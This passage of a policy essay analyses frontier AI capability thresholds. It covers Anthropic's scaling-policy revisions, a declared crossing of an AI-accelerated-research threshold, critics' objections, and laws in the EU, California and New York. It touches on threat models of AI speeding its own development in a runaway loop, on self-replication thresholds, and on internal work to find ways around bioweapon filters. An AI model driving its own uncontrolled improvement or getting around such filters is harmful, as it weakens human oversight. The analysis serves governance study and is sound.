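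The fivefold threshold would be met much later than Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace. On Cotra's assumptions, researchers would have to become roughly 50 to 80 times faster to reach a fivefold pace. That pace must also have lasted for months, and by then a developer could have made more than a year of progress at the old rate. The superhuman-researcher condition might give earlier warning, but only if tests can detect such a model.

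The internal OpenAI figures that Naam used cover the months around GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 and rose more slowly than forecasts implied. They measure what models can do rather than how fast OpenAI improves them, so they cannot show whether the company is near either of its thresholds. They are still a reason to be careful about applying METR's estimate for Anthropic to messier work or to other companies.

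### Measurements that would separate the explanations

More scores from the same kinds of test will help most if analysts check whether the slope keeps changing. A feedback loop and a single training improvement can both double the slope once, but they lead to different slopes afterwards.

| Measurement | If AI is driving a loop | If Anthropic had a single boost |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the index over the next year | Keeps getting steeper | Stays level or falls back |
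| Research teams that give up AI for a few weeks | Fall far behind teams that keep it | Fall behind only a little |
| Timing of speed-ups at other companies | Follows their use of strong research agents | Follows their adoption of new training methods |

A level slope would not rule out a loop, since ideas may be getting harder to find as fast as AI improves at finding them. The trial with and without AI is the most direct test of cause, but staff may refuse to take part, and a few weeks is too short to measure the effect on a finished model. Anthropic could instead count how many useful experiments each team completes and how many of the resulting ideas end up in the next model. The second count is needed because AI may help people run many more experiments that lead nowhere.

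Revenue is a less useful guide. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, rather than from either company growing faster than before.

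METR or another evaluator could test whether the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks by giving successive internal models the same open-ended research projects and having experts rate the results without knowing which model produced them. If scores on gradable tasks started improving twice as fast while the experts' ratings kept improving at the old rate, the index would be overstating the acceleration that matters for AI speeding up its own development.

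Forecasts could test Anthropic's decision to declare a crossing before it had observed one. The company could give METR dated predictions of its next models' scores and of how much AI will speed up development, then let METR publish them once the models are out and the details are no longer sensitive. Scores close to the predictions would support the decision. If progress fell back to the old pace, the November declaration would have been a false alarm, and Anthropic would know how far off its forecasts had been.

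## Should thresholds be fixed in advance or judged case by case?

Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold in February, April and July 2026, and declared in November that it had met the threshold. The company may have been improving a badly drafted rule as it learned more, or it may always be able to decide afterwards what its rule meant. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, and that is the main argument for fixing thresholds in advance.

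A developer that sets a threshold before it has a model to sell gives up little by committing to it. Later, when customers are waiting and rivals are close behind, it has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result generously. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it had not designed its tests in one field to show the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. If the policy had required only "regular" tests and an "adequate" margin, nobody could have said that Anthropic had missed either.

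The same review supports the case for judgment. Anthropic concluded that the three-month deadline had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. It also replaced the sixfold margin with rough forecasts, because it judged the science too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

A threshold fixed in advance can be too low or too high. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model showed a certain ability to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had specified did not require those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. The 2.8-fold threshold in its weapons-planning trial was, if anything, too high. Claude Opus 4 scored below it, but Anthropic added the safeguards anyway because it could not rule out the danger.

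### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold came with required safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place in time. But it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

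In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its dangerous-capability tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, extended that flexibility to the consequences of test results.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At a threshold | Required safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry |
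| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| Later safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review of that account | Some expert input | Full review, but required only in narrow circumstances |

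Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research centre GovAI, explain in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic previously started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

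An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps part of the company's old promise to pause. If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic will delay it in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then waits until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It then waits until its own safeguards are as good. Both situations require evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which a company will rarely have.

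### Risk reports, the roadmap and outside review

A risk report has to describe the threats, the evidence about models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It also has to disclose any notable failure to maintain the safeguards described in the previous report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed one such failure, in which the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. No capability threshold would have revealed this, because the fault was in the safeguards.

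Readers of the reports may be relying on information that is seven months old, because each report covers the position up to 30 days before publication and the next may be six months away. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in seven months. To reduce this delay, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

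The roadmap replaces distant standards with nearer goals. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around the chemical and biological filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so outsiders know little about how hard the goal was.

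External review is meant to correct for this. A reviewer gets a nearly unredacted version of the risk report and has 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, the policy requires one only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

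METR's review of the August report was voluntary, covered only the section on automated research, and appeared about twelve weeks after the report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is a workable compromise for a first attempt, but readers still cannot check a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence.

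### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed consequences

Anthropic gave three connected reasons for the rewrite. It said that because of the "zone of ambiguity", its thresholds had done little to persuade governments and rivals, that the American government had become less interested in regulating AI, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had said that the security needed against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

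Anthropic also relied on its argument that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) denies that the change was a reluctant concession. He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Protecting models against misuse for weapons required many departments to cooperate, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the policy. But the next level seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope they would not need to meet the standard soon.

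Karnofsky's strongest argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

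Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and either safeguards or a pause would prevent all of it. Under the rule for acting under doubt, safeguards with a burden of 1 unit are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1%, but a pause with a burden of 50 units is worthwhile only above 50%. At 20%, the company should already have the safeguards in place, but a pause isn't yet worthwhile. If declaring that the model has crossed the threshold automatically triggers a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. Deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold separately from how to respond removes that reason.

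Karnofsky also expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would look overly alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepts that such a pause might be right in some future circumstances, and has a private document describing them, but he has little confidence that anyone could write them down as a reliable rule.

### The critics

Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they recalled Anthropic employees saying the old policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz wrote one post on whether Anthropic had broken its promises, then a second assessing the new policy on its own terms.

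In that second post, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the policy prevents a release after a finding of danger. Anthropic has to make a strong argument for safety only when it is in the lead, and then "They decide what is a good argument." The appendix also omits the situation Mowshowitz thinks most likely, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. Mowshowitz grants that a risk report may be more honest if it cannot block a release, but readers then have to trust whatever process makes the decision.

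Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, then became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

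The loss of the promise to pause had troubled them most, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports and the roadmap. They pointed out that Anthropic could have fixed more in advance, by promising a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or by requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment depends on what competitors do or on a perfect test, so Karnofsky's objections to a fixed promise to pause do little to justify leaving them out.

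### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 answered

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Criticism | Later change | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing commits Anthropic to pause | 3.1 says that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate | No, since it was already free to |
| Outside review comes too late | 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request one, and requires the trust's approval of reviewers | Partly |
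| Anthropic decides what to redact | 3.4 makes it disclose every redaction | Partly |
| There is no earlier threshold for AI research | 3.4 says one may be sensible but does not set one | No |
| Anthropic judges its own argument before a release | None | No |

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 also reduced a check on the public risk report, which relies on employees who read the unredacted version to object if the public one hides too much. All staff with ordinary clearance used to have access to the unredacted version, but Anthropic now only has to give it to 200 employees.

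Two of the revisions concerned the AI research threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The current text gives an example in which a normal year of progress triples both computing power and the efficiency of methods, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

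In Version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, so progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the trend gives no reason to expect acceleration. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of a runaway loop. It also means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

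### Two tests of the new approach

The November crossing is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared it based on a forecast, before any current model had met the threshold. Under version 2.2, the same declaration would probably have forced Anthropic to pause, meet a security standard that Karnofsky thought unreachable, or use the escape clause, so Anthropic might well have waited for firmer evidence.

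But Anthropic made the declaration in a document for investors, and companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of such documents. Securities law may therefore deserve more credit for the declaration than the new policy does. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

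It is also unclear whether the crossing makes outside review compulsory for the next risk report, due by about mid-February 2027. The requirement applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, while Anthropic's declaration was about its pace of research and future models. Anthropic could reasonably interpret its rule either way, and critics of flexible policies see this kind of leeway as a weakness.

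In cybersecurity, OpenAI had a written "Critical" threshold and restricted Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached it. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's case-by-case judgment therefore led to at least as strong a precaution as OpenAI's rule. However, outsiders could compare Astra with a published definition, and the UK's AI Security Institute later supported OpenAI's rating. Anthropic had no published threshold that required it to withhold Mythos Preview or that would require it to withhold a similar model in the future.

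Karnofsky had also predicted that no leading company would significantly slow its development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause in August is only a partial counterexample, because the main training run stopped for only weeks and the break-in at Hugging Face had already given the company another reason to be careful.

### What the law asks for

Four sets of rules now bear on thresholds, and all four let the developer decide how capable a model has to be before it counts as dangerous.

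The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the thresholds themselves. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a signatory has to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also has to keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The signatory should not proceed if the risk is not acceptable, but it defines "acceptable" itself, subject to questions from the EU's AI Office.

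California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves capability thresholds to developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and then follow it. They can still move a threshold, but if they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

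New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, but it also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor can establish whether a company kept to its threshold, which is valuable, but a company with a very lax threshold could easily pass.

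Legal force can also make companies promise less. If breaking a published commitment is an offence, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to publish goals instead. Mowshowitz suspected this was one reason Anthropic describes its roadmap as a set of goals. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and calls the scaling policy voluntary. The policy also uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms than California does, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

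### Proposals for shared lines

Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic could not act alone, it should press harder for rules that bind everyone. By November 2026, leading companies were proposing some such rules.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing safety standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity could be a good trigger for further testing. If a rule required full danger tests whenever a developer's pretraining loss fell by 0.04, OpenAI would have to run them about every 22 months at its pace before February 2026 and about every three months at its pace since then, without anyone having to notice the change and rewrite the rule. But the trigger would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which came from later training, and loss does not measure whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon.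 The proposal would reduce ambiguity about one kind of progress, but people would still have to judge danger by interpreting the other tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

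The earlier feedback-loop example shows what a three-month wait might achieve. Three advances took 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in total. During each wait, the previous model would continue the work at its slower speed, so the second advance would take 4.5 months and the third would take 3. The total would rise to 13.5 months, and testers would have three months with each model before it influences its successor.

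The wait applies whether or not anyone thinks the new model is dangerous, so it avoids that judgment, which is the hardest. Someone must still decide what counts as "much stronger". That is easier, but developers could try to avoid the wait by improving their models in smaller steps. Ninety days is ample for a cyber test that a model completes in 15 hours, but the 2025 laboratory trial in biology took more than a year to prepare and run, so the wait would leave some questions open.

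Microsoft has called for mandatory government testing. This would remove some causes of ambiguity, because a single tester could use the same tasks, token budgets and elicitation for every company, and would gain nothing from a reassuring result. The British institute's work on Astra suggests that government testing can work in cybersecurity, where a model can attempt something close to the real task. But in biology, a government would face the same slow trials and inconclusive scores as Anthropic.

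Mandatory testing would then mostly change who makes the decision. Anthropic's own policy favours this and recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Mowshowitz does not trust companies to judge themselves, but acknowledges that a government with an arbitrary veto could use it to pressure a company for other reasons. A law could limit that danger by requiring the government to publish its standard before it tests a model and its reasons afterwards. California already requires developers to publish their reasons when they change their frameworks.
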